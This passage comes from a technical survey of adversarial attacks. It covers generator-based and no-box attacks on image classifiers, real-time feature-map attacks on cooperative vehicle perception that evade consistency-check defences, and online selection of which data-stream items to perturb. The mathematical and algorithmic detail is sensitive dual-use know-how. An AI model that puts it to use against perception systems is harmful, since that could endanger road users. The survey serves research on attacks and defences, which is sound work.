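| BIA with attention map | 59.66% | 40.65% |

Results for individual classifiers varied widely around the averages. With the attention map, BIA cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that identifies aircraft from 92.23% to 15.36%, but a different network for the same task still had 47.91% accuracy. Plain BIA lowered the house-number classifier's accuracy only from 96.03% to 90.44%. The specialised classifiers probably started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, as is common for such tasks. If so, they shared many features with the surrogate despite their different labels.

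### Keeping the object's shape inside the generator

Several later generators kept BIA's feature loss and added to it. *Improving Black-box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the generator's internal layers. The usual generator shrinks the picture, passes it through six residual blocks (groups of layers that each add a correction to their input), and enlarges the result.

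To find where the object's shape gets lost, they used a clustering algorithm to split the feature maps in each block into foreground and background, then compared the foreground with the object's true outline. They measured agreement as the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. For BIA, agreement was 36.17% in the first two blocks, 33.79% in the middle two and 30.20% in the last two. Agreement fell from start to end in all six attacks they examined, and the attacks in which it varied less tended to transfer better. Jeong and colleagues concluded that when a generator's features lose the object's shape, it scatters its changes over the background, where they do less harm to other models.

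Their remedy is a second copy of the generator, called the teacher, which changes slowly. If θ stands for the generator's weights and θ′ for the teacher's, each training step updates the teacher by

θ′ ← η · θ′ + (1 − η) · θ

With η = 0.999, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the generator's at each step, so they are roughly an average of the generator's weights over the last thousand steps. This smooths out changes caused by individual batches of pictures.

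A consistency loss then keeps the generator's first two blocks close to the teacher's. For each block it is

max( 0, τ − cos(g, g′) )

where g and g′ are the two networks' features and τ is the similarity below which the penalty begins. Training minimises the feature loss plus 0.7 times the weighted sum of these penalties. The later blocks remain free to add the perturbation. The attacker keeps the teacher as the final generator, which is just as fast because it has the same design.

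The teacher has no separate information about objects. It starts as a copy of the untrained generator and can only keep the early blocks' output close to what they recently produced.

Jeong and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks. They measured the change in success rate on 21 ImageNet victims and the remaining accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. CDA is the generator by Naseer and colleagues.

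| Original attack | Gain in success, ImageNet victims | Accuracy on other tasks, original | Accuracy on other tasks, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 8.55 points | 69.94% | 54.82% |
| LTP | 8.47 points | 49.91% | 40.76% |
| BIA | 1.47 points | 51.07% | 47.11% |
| GAMA | 1.44 points | 48.56% | 46.09% |
| FACL | 1.35 points | 44.05% | 41.78% |
| PDCL | 0.09 points | 43.91% | 43.06% |

The two older attacks improved the most. CDA's success rate rose by 7 to 42 points on 11 of the 21 victims and changed by no more than about one point on the other ten. PDCL, which already used guidance from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, showed almost no improvement on ImageNet victims.

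The location of the constraint seems to matter. BIA's average success rate was 42.55% without a teacher. Constraining the early blocks raised it to 44.02%, while constraining the middle or late blocks lowered it to about 41.9%.

Other results fit the explanation less well. LTP had the second-largest gain, even though its agreement with the object's outline varied more between blocks after the change than before. The averaged teacher also did not help ImageNet attacks without the consistency loss. It left the victims with 48.23% accuracy, compared with 45.17% for plain BIA.

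The gains also depend on settings that Jeong and colleagues chose by looking at the victims, which a zero-query attacker could not do. With η = 0.98 instead of 0.999, the accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers was 51.17%, no lower than under plain BIA.

Besides image classifiers, these generators can disrupt segmentation models, which label every pixel, and object detectors. BIA reduced the average score of two segmentation models from 74.05 to 24.75 and that of two object detectors from 61.69 to 24.72. The teacher lowered these scores by only another 1.35 and 0.20 points.

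### Errors the attack repairs by mistake

A perturbation can also correct a victim's mistake. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, the victim classifies a picture of a pelagic cormorant as an albatross before the attack and correctly after it. Their Accidental Correction Rate (ACR) is the share of originally misclassified pictures that the victim classifies correctly after the attack.

If A is the accuracy before the attack, S the success rate on correctly classified pictures and R the ACR, the definitions imply that

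accuracy after the attack = A · (1 − S) + (1 − A) · R

An adversarially trained Inception-v3 classified 76.33% of clean pictures correctly (A). BIA made it misclassify 14.95% of those (S), but also made it correctly classify 15.30% of the pictures it had originally got wrong (R). The attack therefore changed 11.4% of all pictures from right to wrong and 3.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.8 points to 68.54%. The fooling rate was 24.02%, more than three times the loss of accuracy, because it counts every change of label. The fooling rates that Naseer and colleagues report may be inflated in the same way, especially the low ones.

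Attacks usually correct few of a victim's errors. BIA corrected 8.53% of the errors of the 21 ImageNet victims on average, or roughly 2% of all pictures, and the teacher reduced this share, the ACR, to 8.32%. The ACR can be calculated from the other three quantities in the equation, so it is most useful when a paper would otherwise report only one of them.

### A surrogate from twenty pictures

All the generators above depend on a classifier trained on a large collection of pictures. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) assumes that the attacker has no such classifier and has at most 20 pictures from two classes, including the one to alter.

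An ordinary classifier trained on 20 pictures mostly memorises them. Adversarial examples made on such a surrogate left eight ImageNet victims with an average accuracy of 81.29%. Li and colleagues therefore trained auto-encoders, which output a picture instead of a label and overfit less. They tried three tasks:

- The network receives a rotated picture and has to produce the upright version.
- It receives a picture cut into four shuffled tiles and has to put them back in order.
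- It receives any picture of a class and has to produce one fixed picture of that class, the prototype.

The prototype task minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ)‖²

where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the auto-encoder and p(yᵢ) is the prototype for the class of xᵢ. If the classes are dogs and cars, every dog has to come out as the same dog and every car as the same car. The network can only do this if it tells the classes apart. Training several decoders on one encoder, each with its own pair of prototypes, provides more examples to learn from.

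To attack a dog picture, Li and colleagues changed it so that the output moved away from the dog prototype and towards the car. They used 200 steps of I-FGSM, followed by 100 steps that pushed the encoder's features further in the direction already found. With a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255), the eight victims had the following average accuracy:

| Surrogate | Victims' accuracy |
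|---|---|
| Classifier trained on 20 pictures | 81.29% |
| Auto-encoder that copies its input | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder, shuffled tiles | 46.04% |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, one decoder | 33.94% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 36.26% |

The best auto-encoder beat a surrogate trained on 1.2 million pictures, but the attack on ResNet-50 used plain I-FGSM, which transfers poorly. Adding momentum or input variation would probably have put the pretrained surrogate ahead.

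Li and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, training each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. The service correctly identified all the unaltered faces but only 15.40% of the altered ones. An attack from ArcFace, a face-recognition model trained on millions of images, reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 14.29%. At the slightly smaller budget of 0.08, ArcFace's advantage was much clearer, with accuracy at 21.85% compared with 33.67% for the auto-encoder surrogates.

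The attacker makes up for the lack of data with computing time. Each picture needs a new surrogate, trained for up to 15,000 steps before the 300 steps of the attack begin, so the training is not amortised across pictures. The prototype method also needs labels, though only to separate two classes.

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present an attack that requires no training. They claim an average success rate of 98.13% against ten ImageNet models, 29.39 percentage points higher than earlier no-box attacks.

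### A generator from 4,000 unlabelled pictures

*PGA* ("prior-free generative attack"), published in 2026, brings the speed of a generator to the no-box setting. The attacker trains both the surrogate and the generator from scratch on a few thousand unlabelled pictures.

Without labels, the surrogate has to learn from the pictures alone. SimSiam, a common method for this, distorts each picture in two ways and trains the network to give both versions similar features. With little data, this training can fail, for example by producing a network that gives every picture the same features. PGA counters this by giving the surrogate harder discrimination tasks as training proceeds. The generator then learns to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, much as in BIA, with additional losses that encourage finely detailed changes across the whole picture.

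The tests covered 14 ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 16/255. Five of them were transformers or MLPs, which also divide the picture into patches but mix them without attention. PGA's average success rates were:

| Training pictures | Nine convolutional networks | Five transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 from ImageNet | 71.39% | 47.50% |
| 2,000 from ImageNet | 67.59% | 42.51% |
| 4,000 of flowers | 64.38% | 43.72% |
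| 4,000 paintings | 62.42% | 41.71% |

Most of the improvement comes from the surrogate. BIA's generator, trained against a SimSiam surrogate, fooled the convolutional networks on 54.18% of pictures. Replacing only the surrogate with PGA's raised this to 65.44%, and using PGA's generator as well added six more points.

The results vary widely between victims. The generator trained on paintings succeeded on 83.95% of pictures against VGG-16, 28.14% against the convolutional SE-ResNet-101, and 15.06% against Swin-B, a transformer. Success also depends heavily on which layer of the surrogate is attacked. Attacking the second of the surrogate's four stages gave the 71.39% in the table, while the last stage gave 65.35% and the pooling layer before the first stage gave only 39.00%. Earlier work had also favoured middle layers, so an attacker has some guidance on which layer to choose.

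### Attacking a whole class of classifiers

Every generator so far trains against one surrogate, and nothing guarantees that it will work on another model. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Bose and colleagues look for an attack that works on an entire class F of classifiers, such as all networks of a given design. They describe the problem as a game:

max over g of min over f in F of E[ ℓ( f(g(x, y, z)), y ) ]

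The generator g takes a picture x, its label y and random noise z, and alters the picture within the perturbation budget. It is trained to raise the loss ℓ of f, the classifier in F with the lowest loss on the altered pictures. In practice, the two networks train in turn. The classifier is trained to label the generator's latest pictures correctly, and the generator is trained to fool the updated classifier. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation alternates in a similar way, but it trains its classifier on the victim's outputs, whereas the classifier here needs only labelled pictures.

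The noise z lets the generator vary its attack. Suppose F consists of classifiers A and B, and the attacker doesn't know which one is the victim. Each picture allows two perturbations, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. An attacker who always uses the first never fools B, but choosing between them at random fools either classifier half the time. A defender who picks A or B at random limits any attack to the same rate, so neither side can guarantee a better result.

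The main theoretical result is that such a balance, or equilibrium, exists in the general game. If V is the loss at equilibrium, the optimal generator g* satisfies

E[ ℓ( f(g*(x, y, z)), y ) ] ≥ V for every f in F

V is also the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier in F can achieve, which is the loss perfect adversarial training would reach. The attacker therefore loses nothing by choosing a generator before learning which classifier in F is the victim.

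The standard argument for such an equilibrium needs three assumptions. The loss must be convex in the classifier's predictions, as cross-entropy is. The class F must be convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of any two classifiers in F gives another classifier in F. The generator must be able to produce any random mixture of the perturbations the budget allows. The guarantee is useful only if the victim belongs to F and the attacked pictures come from the distribution used in the game.

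Real networks don't satisfy all of these conditions. Averaging the predictions of two networks generally gives a function that a single network of the same size cannot reproduce, so the networks of one design are not a convex class. Alternating gradient steps may also fail to find the equilibrium. Even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees a certain average loss, not an error count. If F contains a robust classifier, V is low and the guarantee is weak.

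### Where success falls

**Targeted attacks** are largely untested in this line of work. Naseer and colleagues define a targeted version of their loss but report no success rates for it. BIA's loss only pushes an image's features away from those of the original, not toward a target, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's labels can't choose a target label. AnyAttack, a later generator aimed at multimodal models, avoids this problem by using an image as the target instead of a label.

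**Robust victims** are much harder to fool than ordinary ones. BIA succeeded on 10% to 15% of pictures against three adversarially trained classifiers, and adding the teacher of Jeong and colleagues raised each rate by less than one percentage point. Defences that only process the input were weaker. BIA succeeded on 20.24% of pictures after JPEG compression and on 44.59% after random resizing and padding, and the teacher raised these rates to 23.74% and 51.63%.

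Naseer and colleagues had reported much higher rates, between 64.8% and 74.6%, against three models from ensemble adversarial training, and between 75.9% and 85.2% when they slightly blurred the generator's output. But they used a budget of 16/255, and those models had been trained to resist weaker transfer attacks. They also found that longer training made their generator better against ordinary networks and worse against these robust ones, so an attacker who does not know whether the victim has a defence has to guess when to stop training.

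**Other architectures** remain difficult to attack, especially when the attacker may change only a few pixels. Sparse generators select which pixels to change and how. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, trained such generators against ResNet-50 to change about 10% of the pixels, by at most 10/255 each. After every pass through the training data, their method raises the penalty for changed pixels if the generator changes too many, and lowers it if it changes too few.

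The best generator succeeded on 83.12% of pictures against ResNet-50 itself, 42.09% on average against five other convolutional networks, and 13.45% on average against five transformers. The feedback accounts for part of this success, since the same generator with a fixed penalty reached only 32.99% against the five other convolutional networks and 9.08% against the transformers. Sparse attacks that optimise each picture separately reached at most 20.27% and 6.93%.

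The generators' lead partly reflects how Song and Jung counted pixels. The generators meet the 10% limit only on average, so they can use more pixels on difficult pictures. When Song and Jung applied the limit to every picture and counted violations as failures, the success rate of the generator with a fixed penalty fell to 7.95% across all ten victims, below the 13.60% of the best separately optimised attack. With feedback, it reached 13.74%, and another generator with feedback reached 15.72%.

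## Attacks within a time limit: vehicles that share what they perceive

In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data several times a second, and an alteration that arrives late no longer fits the scene. An attacker on the road therefore can't wait for a slow attack to finish, as someone uploading an altered photograph usually can. A trained generator is faster than such attacks and alters a picture in milliseconds.

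Vehicles share data because their own sensors miss things. Most systems use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and cannot detect what is behind a parked lorry. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three designs by what the vehicles send. In early fusion they send raw LiDAR points, which takes a lot of bandwidth. In late fusion they send only a list of detected objects. In intermediate fusion, the dominant design according to *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), each vehicle runs the first part of a detection network, the encoder, and sends the resulting feature map. This map is a grid of the road seen from above, with a set of numbers in each cell. The receiving vehicle aligns the maps with its own, fuses them, and detects objects in the result.

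An attacker who controls one of the vehicles can add a perturbation to the feature map that vehicle sends. No person looks at the feature map, so the perturbation only has to evade automatic checks.

### A tenth of a second

A LiDAR sensor typically completes a scan every 100 ms, and the receiving vehicle fuses maps from the same moment. An attack that takes 5.7 seconds is therefore 57 scans late. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 80 metres in that time, so a perturbation meant to hide it would be applied where the car no longer is.

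The attacker has less than 100 ms, because it has to send its map before it knows what the victim's sensor will record in the same scan. Zhang and colleagues solved this by computing each perturbation from the previous scan and shifting it to fit the next one, with a single gradient step per scan. Their attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated scenarios and ran in real time on three real vehicles. But the attacker needed white-box access to attack intermediate fusion. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had already described the general problem for streaming data, in which an attacker observes only past data and can alter only what comes next.

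In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) played quiet noise in a room to stop hidden microphones from transcribing live conversation. Their network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of noise for the speech that follows. It forecasts half a second ahead to leave time for recording and playback, although the network itself needs only 14 ms. They trained it with full access to DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, so that the noise would disrupt whatever the speaker was likely to say next.

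The noise raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%. In real time, PGD raised it only to 20.5%, because its perturbations were computed on speech that had just ended and were out of date for the speech that followed. The test did not even count the three seconds PGD needed. When PGD had the whole recording in advance, the rate reached 100.9% (it can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors). The trained network was much weaker against Wav2Vec2, a recogniser not used in its training, where it raised the error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%.

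### Passing for an honest vehicle

A vehicle can check incoming messages against its own observations only where its sensors work well, but it gains most from other vehicles' data in places it cannot observe. In *Pretend Benign*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) built an attack called PB that exploits this weakness. They also proposed predicting upcoming features from past ones to make up for delays.

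PB treats each part of the map according to what the victim detects alone and what all the vehicles' data indicate together:

| Victim alone | All data together | What PB does |
|---|---|---|
| A clear object | Not considered | Keeps it detectable |
| A doubtful object | An object | Suppresses it |
| A doubtful object | No object | Strengthens it |
| Nothing | An object the attacker also detects | Suppresses it |
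| Nothing | Nothing | Invents an object, preferably near the attacker and far from the victim |

PB agrees with the victim wherever the victim's confidence is high. Elsewhere, it does the opposite of what an honest vehicle would do, which is to confirm real objects, correct false ones and add those the victim missed.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests PB on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset. It measures average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the detected and true boxes is at least half of the space they cover together.

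The main victim used PointPillars as its encoder and V2VNet as its fusion method. Its AP was 0.91 without an attack, 0.31 under PGD and 0.53 under PB. But two defences that check for disagreement with the victim's own view, ROBOSAC and FLD, rejected every PGD message and accepted every PB message. With either defence in place, AP under PGD was at least 0.88, while PB's effect was unchanged.

PB needs the victim's gradients, and its perturbations transfer poorly to models with other encoders. It also runs 30 optimisation steps per message, which took more than five seconds.

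### From surrogates to a stored set of patches

TrPB, the first of two new versions in the 2026 paper, removes the need for the victim's gradients. Lin and colleagues combined two encoders, PointPillars and SECOND, with three fusion methods to make six models. In each test, one was the victim and the other five were surrogates. TrPB works out PB's regions on every surrogate and merges them. It protects only the objects that all the surrogates detect clearly, and suppresses a doubtful object only if most of them identify it as real. For false detections and objects the victim misses, any one surrogate's output is enough. TrPB then optimises one perturbation for all five surrogates, as ensemble attacks on images do.

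The merging rule balances damage against the risk of detection. When the attack used only regions that every surrogate agreed on, it did little damage. When it used every region that any surrogate proposed, FLD caught 15% of the messages. The rule Lin and colleagues chose alters less than 2% of the map.

TrPB is still far too slow for moving traffic. It runs five surrogates and a full optimisation for each message, which took between 4.8 and 5.7 seconds on OPV2V. The second version, RT-TrPB, does this work in advance on training scenes and reduces the results to two components:

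- A small network learns to predict the merged regions directly from the feature maps the vehicles share.
- A dictionary stores typical patches of perturbation, sorted by the type of region and by its shape and orientation. There are at most 50 entries.

Each dictionary entry summarises many optimised patches. For every value in a patch, it stores the sign that most patches share and the average size of the changes. If three patches change a value by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, the entry stores +0.2. A plain average would give only +0.07, because opposite signs partly cancel.

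During the attack, the network marks the regions, and the program looks up a patch for each region, resizes it and adds it to the map. This method falls between a universal perturbation and an attack generator.

Both components are necessary. Generating a perturbation took 727 ms with the dictionary alone, because the surrogates still had to find the regions, and 5,026 ms with the region predictor alone. It took 54 ms with both, compared with 5,690 ms for TrPB.

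### What the speed costs

The following figures are AP at 0.5 on OPV2V, without a defence. The times are for generating one perturbation on a desktop graphics card.

| Victim | No attack | PB (white-box) | TrPB | RT-TrPB | Time, TrPB | Time, RT-TrPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars + V2VNet | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 5,690 ms | 54 ms |
| PointPillars + AttFusion | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 4,811 ms | 53 ms |
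| PointPillars + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 5,658 ms | 40 ms |
| SECOND + V2VNet | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 5,655 ms | 47 ms |
| SECOND + AttFusion | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4,791 ms | 45 ms |
| SECOND + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 5,648 ms | 43 ms |

RT-TrPB, the faster attack, did less damage than TrPB to three of the six models and slightly more to the other three. The results were also mixed on two other datasets, with PointPillars and V2VNet as the victim. On V2XSet, a simulation with realistic noise, TrPB reduced AP from 0.86 to 0.71 and RT-TrPB reduced it to 0.76. On V2V4Real, recorded with two real vehicles, TrPB reduced AP from 0.53 to 0.40 and RT-TrPB reduced it to 0.35.

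For PointPillars with V2VNet, the shortcut beat the method it approximates, and the improvement came from the region predictor. Stored patches lowered AP by 0.25 when used in the surrogates' regions and by 0.30 when used in the predicted ones. The predictor marks a fixed number of cells, so it may simply cover more of the map.

The ranking also depends on how accurate a detection has to be to count. Under RT-TrPB, SECOND with AttFusion still had an AP of 0.91 at a lenient threshold of 0.3, but only 0.53 at a strict threshold of 0.7. The model found most objects but placed their boxes badly. At the strict threshold, RT-TrPB did more damage than TrPB, which left an AP of 0.59.

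In another test, large position errors led a defence to reject every other vehicle, leaving PointPillars with V2VNet to rely on its own sensor. Its AP at the strict threshold was then 0.57, compared with 0.56 under the fast attack, RT-TrPB. RT-TrPB therefore removed the benefit of sharing data but left the victim hardly worse off than a car driving alone. White-box PB left it considerably worse off, with an AP of 0.42.

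### What "zero-query" leaves out

RT-TrPB is zero-query in the sense that the attacker never learns what the victim detects, either in preparation or during the attack. But with every scan, the attacker receives a feature map from inside the victim's network, because the purpose of the system is to share these maps. Customers of an image-recognition service never get this kind of internal data.

The attack depends heavily on this information. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on PointPillars with V2VNet, with FLD in place, but gave RT-TrPB only the attacker's own features and the vehicles' relative positions. The loss in AP shrank from 0.30 to 0.09, and 37.3% of messages got past FLD, down from 97.6%. When several attackers pooled their features, the loss was 0.26 and about 80% of messages got past FLD.

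The shared map also creates a timing problem. RT-TrPB's region predictor appears to use the victim's map from the current scan, so the attacker would have to receive the map, compute the perturbation and deliver its own message before the victim fuses the data. The 54 ms covers only the computation. Zhang and colleagues had criticised an earlier attack as unrealistic because it assumed access to the current scan's data. An attacker who used the previous scan instead would probably do somewhat less damage.

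The attacker must also send features in a format that the victim can fuse, and Lin and colleagues limit their claim to victims with compatible formats. In many proposed systems, compatibility means that every vehicle runs the same model. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) assumes this, and *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) explains that a manufacturer or service provider usually trains one model and distributes it to all the vehicles. Anyone who takes over a vehicle then has white-box access and doesn't need surrogates. A black-box attack is useful mainly where vehicles with different models translate their features into a common format.

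Finally, the unseen victims were similar to the surrogates. Each victim shared its encoder with two of the five surrogates and its fusion method with another. A harder test of TrPB apparently used three surrogates that all had the encoder the victim did not use. The average loss in AP with FLD in place was 0.18 in that test, compared with 0.27 when the three surrogates included both encoders.

### Checking messages over time

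ROBOSAC and FLD judge each scan separately, and they missed nearly all of RT-TrPB's messages on OPV2V. ROBOSAC even lowered the AP of SECOND with AttFusion under attack from 0.83 to 0.74, presumably because it rejected honest vehicles and kept the attacker.

Lin and colleagues propose a defence called STTrust, which also compares each vehicle's messages over time. It works in three stages:

1. It rejects a message that clearly conflicts with the victim's own view.
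2. It takes the objects in the sender's previous map, moves them to where they should be now, and compares them with the new map. Real objects move smoothly, while PB's inventions tend to appear, jump and vanish.
3. It keeps a trust score for each sender. New senders must pass several checks in a row before the victim uses their data, and repeated failures lead to a permanent ban.

On OPV2V, STTrust raised the AP of PointPillars with V2VNet under RT-TrPB from 0.61 to 0.88. The AP would be 0.89 if the victim rejected only the attacker, so STTrust recovered 96% of the loss, although the paper's analysis of STTrust's components gives 81.5% for what seems to be the same test. On V2XSet, STTrust raised the AP only from 0.76 to 0.79, out of a possible 0.83, and so recovered 43% of the loss. It recovered 58% there against TrPB and 78% against PB.

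STTrust recovered 100% on V2V4Real, but that dataset has only two vehicles, so the attacker is the victim's only partner. A defence that rejected every message would achieve the same result.

The defence also rejects many honest messages. On OPV2V it stopped 95% of RT-TrPB's messages but accepted only about 70% of honest ones. Without the trust score, it accepted 94% of honest messages but stopped only 38.5% of the attacks. Position errors of around 20 cm reduced the acceptance of honest messages to 4.4%, though with errors that large the maps no longer lined up, so shared data were of little use. V2XSet's realistic noise may have caused some of the same problems.

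An attacker who knows about STTrust could try to make its false objects move smoothly. Lin and colleagues tested one way of doing this, changing white-box PB so that successive perturbations were more alike, but STTrust still rejected more than 98% of the messages. They caution that other ways of imitating smooth motion might work better. All these results come from a single preprint by one group, which designed both the attacks and the defence.

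## Choosing which items of a data stream to attack

An attacker who alters every message gives a defence like STTrust many chances to detect the attack. Altering only a few may be safer, if the attacker can tell in time which ones are worth the risk. Mladenovic and colleagues study this as an online selection problem, in which the attacker may alter at most k of n passing items, such as a car's sensor readings, and each decision is final.

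Each item has a value, the victim's loss on the altered version:

vᵢ = ℓ( f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ )

Here x′ᵢ is the altered item and yᵢ is its correct label. The attacker wants the k items with the highest total value, since a high loss usually means the victim mislabels the item.

The attacker has to alter every item to learn its value before deciding whether to send the altered version, so the limit k does not save computing time here. Stateful detection, which Mladenovic and colleagues also cite, would find no near-identical queries because each attack changes a different item. A defence that checks every item for tampering would be a better reason to attack rarely.

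### The secretary problem

If the attacker can compute the victim's loss, it faces the secretary problem, which first appeared in print in 1960, according to *The secretary returns* (2014). An employer interviews n candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject the first n/e candidates, about 37%, and then accept the first who is better than everyone before. For large n, this finds the best candidate with probability 1/e, or about 0.368. In the k-secretary problem, the employer hires k people and wants the highest total value.

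Researchers compare strategies by their competitive ratio. A strategy has ratio C if, for large n,

average value of the chosen items ≥ C · (value of the best k items)

A ratio of 0.4 guarantees that, averaged over all possible orders of the stream, an attacker gets at least 40% of what they could get by seeing the whole stream before choosing. The guarantee holds for any set of values, as long as they arrive in random order.

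### Watching first, then choosing

The algorithms that Mladenovic and colleagues compare all begin by observing the first t items without attacking. They store the k highest values in a list, then use it in different ways:

- **OPTIMISTIC** compares each new item with the lowest value left on the list. If the item is higher, the attacker attacks it and deletes that value. The list gets no new values, so the threshold rises after each attack.
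- **VIRTUAL** keeps the list up to date, so that it always holds the k highest values so far. A new item that beats the lowest value replaces it, but the attacker attacks the item only if the replaced value came from the first t items.
- **SINGLE-REF** uses one fixed threshold, the r-th highest of the first t values, and attacks the first k items that beat it.
- **VIRTUAL+**, the new algorithm, updates the list as VIRTUAL does but attacks every item that enters it, until it has made k attacks.

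VIRTUAL can never make more than k attacks, because its list starts with only k values from the first phase. *Extension of Simple Algorithms to the Matroid Secretary Problem* (2022) notes that VIRTUAL is far easier to analyse than OPTIMISTIC. But VIRTUAL's extra condition rejects many good items, and it isn't needed to enforce the limit, since counting the attacks is enough.

Suppose k = 2 and ten items arrive with the values 3, 10, 5, 1, 7, 6, 9, 4, 8 and 2. The attacker observes the first four, so the list starts as 10 and 5.

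| Value | List before it arrives | OPTIMISTIC | VIRTUAL | VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10, 5 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| 6 | 10, 7 | No | No | No |
| 9 | 10, 7 | No, only 10 is left to beat | No, the 7 it replaces arrived after the first phase | Attack |
| 4, 8, 2 | 10, 9 | No | No | Finished |

The second column shows the list for VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL+. VIRTUAL+ gets 7 + 9 = 16 out of a possible 19, while the two older algorithms get 7 and leave one attack unused. SINGLE-REF with a threshold of 5 would attack 7 and 6, for a total of 13.

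VIRTUAL+ does worse than VIRTUAL on some streams. If the values arrive as 5, 8, 3, 6, 7, 4, 9, 10, 2 and 1, VIRTUAL+ attacks 7 and 9, while VIRTUAL skips the 9 and attacks 7 and 10.

### The guarantee for small k

For k = 2, the ratio follows from a short calculation. Suppose one of the two best items in the stream arrives just after position j, in the second phase. VIRTUAL+ will attack it unless it has already made two attacks. It has made none if the two best of the first j items both arrived during the first phase, which has a probability of about (t/j)². The probability that it has made exactly one is about 2(t/j)² · ln(j/t). With α = t/n and x = j/n, averaging over all positions gives

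C₂ = ∫ from α to 1 of (α/x)² · (1 + 2 ln(x/α)) dx = α · (3(1 − α) + 2α · ln α)

This is highest at α ≈ 0.382, where C₂ ≈ 0.427. The attacker should therefore let the first 38% of the stream go by.

Mladenovic and colleagues prove a similar formula for every k of at least 2, which guarantees ratios of at least 0.427, 0.457 and 0.476 for k = 2, 3 and 4. Albers and Ladewig (2019), in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, had found 0.41 for SINGLE-REF at k = 2 and 0.4168 for an older algorithm. Mladenovic and colleagues call VIRTUAL+ the best single-threshold algorithm for k below 5. Their proof shows that it beats the known ones but doesn't rule out a better one. Algorithms with many thresholds can reach the optimum, but the attacker has to solve a large optimisation problem to set the thresholds.

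SINGLE-REF has a higher ratio than VIRTUAL+ from k = 5 to k = 100. At k = 100, its ratio is 0.75 and that of VIRTUAL+ is 0.596. Mladenovic and colleagues also claim that VIRTUAL+ improves on SINGLE-REF for k above 100, but only because Albers and Ladewig had not computed SINGLE-REF's ratios beyond that point.

VIRTUAL+ is poorly suited to large k. Between positions t and j, about k · ln(j/t) items enter its list, so it runs out of attacks near position e · t. To have attacks left until the end, it must skip about 1/e of the stream, and it misses the best items that arrive there. Its ratio therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, as k grows, while the ratio of the algorithm that Robert Kleinberg published when he introduced the k-secretary problem in 2005 approaches 1.

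### Choosing by a surrogate's estimate

A black-box attacker alters each item using a surrogate g and estimates its value from the surrogate's loss:

Vᵢ = ℓ( g(x′ᵢ), yᵢ )

Mladenovic and colleagues call this the stochastic k-secretary problem. The attacker sees the estimates Vᵢ, but the true values vᵢ determine its result. They assume that an item among the k highest true values has a probability of at least γ of also being among the k highest estimates. If C is the ratio of VIRTUAL+ with known values, the ratio Cₛ with estimates then satisfies

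γ · C ≤ Cₛ ≤ C

With k = 2 and γ = 0.5, for example, Cₛ lies between about 0.21 and 0.43.

In practice, γ can be very small. Mladenovic and colleagues compared how surrogates and victims ranked 10,000 altered images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. On average, the surrogate's top ten included fewer than one of the victim's top ten. For the top 1,000, they shared between 227 and 333 images. With k = 10, γ is therefore below 0.1, and the theorem guarantees only about 5% of the best possible total.

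The theorem also assumes that the estimates are independent of one another, which is unlikely because a single surrogate probably makes similar errors on similar images.

In a simulation with 100 items, noise had little effect on the competitive ratio. But the values ran up to about 100 and the noise had a standard deviation of only about 3, so the ranking changed much less than it does between real models.

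### Tests on image classifiers

The attacker can still do well with a poor ranking, because the images it picks have to fool the victim but don't have to be the k images with the highest loss. To measure this, Mladenovic and colleagues shuffled the test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 1,000 times each, and ran five tests on ImageNet. They drew the surrogate and the victim at random from a collection of pretrained models and never queried the victim to build or choose an attack.

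They compared the algorithms with two baselines. One chose k images at random. The other used the same altered images but chose those with the highest loss on the victim, which a real attacker could not know. With k = 100, the victim misclassified the following shares of the submitted images:

| Images and attack | Random choice | OPTIMISTIC | VIRTUAL | SINGLE-REF | VIRTUAL+ | Victim's own loss |
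|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 47.8% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| MNIST, PGD | 67.2% | 48.2% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.2% | 72.8% | 77.1% | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
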